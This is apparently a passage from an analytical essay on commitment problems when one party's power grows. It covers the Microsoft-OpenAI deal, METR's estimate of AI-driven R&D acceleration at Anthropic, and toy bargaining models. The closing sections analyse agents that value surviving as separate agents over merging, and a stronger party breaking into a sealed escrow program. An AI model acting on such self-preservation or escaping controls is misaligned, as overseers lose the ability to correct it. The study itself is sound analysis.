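### Microsoft and OpenAI

Instead of going to war, companies can refuse to cooperate, find other partners or build a replacement. Between 2019 and October 2025, when the two companies revised their partnership, Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). It also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to supplying its computing power. At the start, OpenAI needed money and computers far more than Microsoft needed OpenAI's models. A few years later, those models were among the most valuable products in the industry.

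The earlier terms tied some of Microsoft's rights to AGI, which OpenAI had publicly defined as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early to end or change those rights. The contract therefore risked cutting Microsoft's benefits just when OpenAI became most powerful.

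Both sides got something from the revision:

- **OpenAI** became free to develop products with other companies and to buy computing power elsewhere, although The Decoder notes that it still had to run the products it sells through its programming interface on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In a separate article, Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital.
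- **Microsoft** kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and could now pursue AGI on its own. OpenAI also agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) puts OpenAI's additional commitment to buy Azure services at $250 billion.

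This looks like a limited-commitment contract in which the growing party, OpenAI, has won more freedom. Microsoft gave up control over whom OpenAI could work with, but in return it got rights that would last longer and be harder for OpenAI to end.

Microsoft's shares protected it better than a fixed payment would have. Its stake fell from 32.5% (excluding OpenAI's latest funding rounds) to about 27%, but the smaller stake was worth about $135 billion. If Microsoft had instead lent OpenAI $13 billion in 2019 at 10% interest, OpenAI would have owed it about $23 billion by 2025.

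Since then, Microsoft and OpenAI have become more dependent on each other in some ways. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026). In the next quarter, the revenue reached $10 billion, which was about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop, 2026). If OpenAI took its business elsewhere, Microsoft would have a lot of computing capacity to fill. A supplier that builds for one large customer faces the same danger of hold-up as Fisher Body did.

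Outside investors improved OpenAI's bargaining position by giving it other sources of money, but they also made demands. The Japanese investor SoftBank, for example, made part of its planned investment depend on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025.

Even when nobody sues, courts stop OpenAI from cancelling Microsoft's shares just because it no longer needs Microsoft, and stop Microsoft from taking OpenAI's models by force. The panel on AGI works like an arbitrator. Powell notes that companies often prefer binding arbitration to a costly lawsuit, but that arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. The case is therefore good evidence that contracts and shares can survive a large change in relative power when courts protect them, but poor evidence about agents that can overpower the court.

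### How fast AI is changing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how fast one AI company's position can change. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

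The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an overall uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

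Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so progress in algorithms must become perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

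Faster progress at one company changes relative power only if others don't speed up just as much. Suppose they don't, and that at the old pace A's chance of winning would have risen from 0.3 to 0.33 by the next period. Suppose also that this gain is proportional to A's pace of progress.

| A's progress relative to the old pace | A's chance next period | Does B keep the peace if A sets later terms? |
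|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.333 | Yes |
| 1.4 | 0.342 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.36 | No |
| 2.9 | 0.387 | No |

The peace fails at about 1.5 times the old pace, which is within METR's range. All of these rises would still be small enough for peace if B could set the later terms. The example is only illustrative, because nobody knows how benchmark gains would change the chance of winning a conflict. But it shows that a contract safe at one rate of progress can fail at twice that rate, even if neither party's goals have changed.

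The gap between the parties could also widen faster over time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra argues that better AI could further speed up work on the next AI. If A's gain doubled each period, from 0.03 to 0.06 then 0.12, B would have reason to act before the larger gains arrived.

B might also misjudge how fast A is growing. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a sensible commercial reason, but it leaves rivals to guess at Anthropic's strength, much as Russia had to guess at Japan's in 1904, because Anthropic can't reveal its strength without giving up some of its advantage.

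### Sharing the result instead of fixing a payment

A's promise can take several forms, which are easiest to compare in a case where peace would clearly fail. Suppose A's chance of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.6. B can get 6.3 by fighting now but only 4.24 from peace if A sets the later terms, a shortfall of 2.06.

A could promise B a permanent 65% share of the resource. This would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, so both would prefer it to a war today. But in the next period, A could expect 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 from fighting, while its 35% share would still be worth 3.5. A would then demand better terms, and B knows this in advance. A share in a joint firm is no more reliable than a fixed payment if the stronger owner can take over the firm.

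Shares are more useful when an enforcer exists and A's growth makes the resource more valuable. If the yield doubles to 2 per period, a fixed payment of 0.65 gives B less than a third of it, while a 65% share pays 1.3. The share protects B from being left behind, as Microsoft's stake protected Microsoft.

A's growth also makes the deal harder to enforce, as happens when rivals exchange shares of their earnings. If the enforcer can impose a penalty worth only 1 per period, A would keep making the fixed payment of 0.65 but would stop paying the 1.3, so the penalties have to grow too.

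### Giving up the source of future power

A could instead limit how strong it becomes. If it caps its future chance of winning at 0.34, B can get up to 6.35 from peace and has no reason to attack. A then needs to give B only 6.3 and keeps 3.7, compared with 2.7 from a war. A gains from the cap as long as it loses less than 1 in other ways by accepting it.

Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation. States that gained territory often let their rivals gain some too, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, mentions demilitarised zones and abandoned arms programmes as similar measures, and asks why rising states don't always prevent wars this way.

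Bargaining is harder when the thing A gives up may make B much stronger. In 1939, the Soviet Union wanted some small Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries went to war. Powell shows that this problem is less serious when the parties can transfer power in small pieces. If both are very patient and war destroys a tenth of the resource, war is certain only if a single transfer changes the chance of winning by at least about 11 percentage points. Computers are easy to hand over in small batches, but a single model that gives its owner a decisive advantage may not be easy to divide.

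This remedy needs no enforcer if A can't reverse it and B can verify it. Dismantling a factory nearly meets both conditions, but deleting a program doesn't, because A may have kept a copy or be able to train another. If A can rebuild its advantage before B notices, the original problem returns, and they need someone to inspect A's computers for as long as the danger lasts.

### Leaving assets with a third party

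B is short by 2.06, so A could try to pay B that amount from other savings. If A pays today, B can take the money and attack anyway. If A promises to pay next period, it will by then be strong enough to refuse. A third party can solve this problem by holding the money until B's chance to attack has passed. To be worth 2.06 today, the payment next period must be 2.06/0.9 ≈ 2.29. The third party gives the money to B if B has kept the peace and returns it to A if B has attacked.

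That is more than the resource yields in two periods, so a party whose only wealth is the resource can't afford it. Outside investors could lend A the money, since peace makes A richer, but they would face a problem like B's when the loan came due.

The third party is an enforcer, but it has a smaller job than a court because it has to protect only 2.29 from A, not the whole resource. This is realistic if it can keep the assets where A can't reach them even after growing stronger. A sealed program such as the Airlock could release the money automatically, as long as A couldn't break into it or control the computer it runs on. If A became much more capable, it might well get better at breaking into computers, so B would have to trust the program to withstand the future A, not just the present one.

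### Merging before the shift

If A and B merge before A grows stronger, A will never be a separate party with more power. They could toss a weighted coin that gives B a 68% chance of winning, then build a successor that serves only the winner's goal. If each cares only about how well its own goal is served, B expects 6.8 and A expects 3.2, and both do better than they would by fighting. Any chance of B winning between 63% and 73% would work. A can't get better terms by waiting, because B will attack if A waits.

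But the merger has to be complete before power shifts. If building the successor and transferring the assets takes two periods, A's chance of winning will have doubled halfway through, and A can then stop and ask for more. The faster power shifts, the less time the parties have to check the successor, and a successor built in a hurry is more likely to have the wrong goal.

Self-regarding agents may turn down the merger even when the alternative is war. Suppose A and B each value surviving as a separate agent at *v*, and a war destroys the loser. One of them survives a war, so their payoffs from fighting add up to 9 + *v*. Neither remains separate after a merger, so their payoffs from merging add up to only 10. If *v* is more than 1, no choice of odds can make both prefer merging to fighting. A peaceful contract would give them a total of 10 + 2*v*, more than war or merging, but A still has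 to find a way to make its promise hold once it is stronger.
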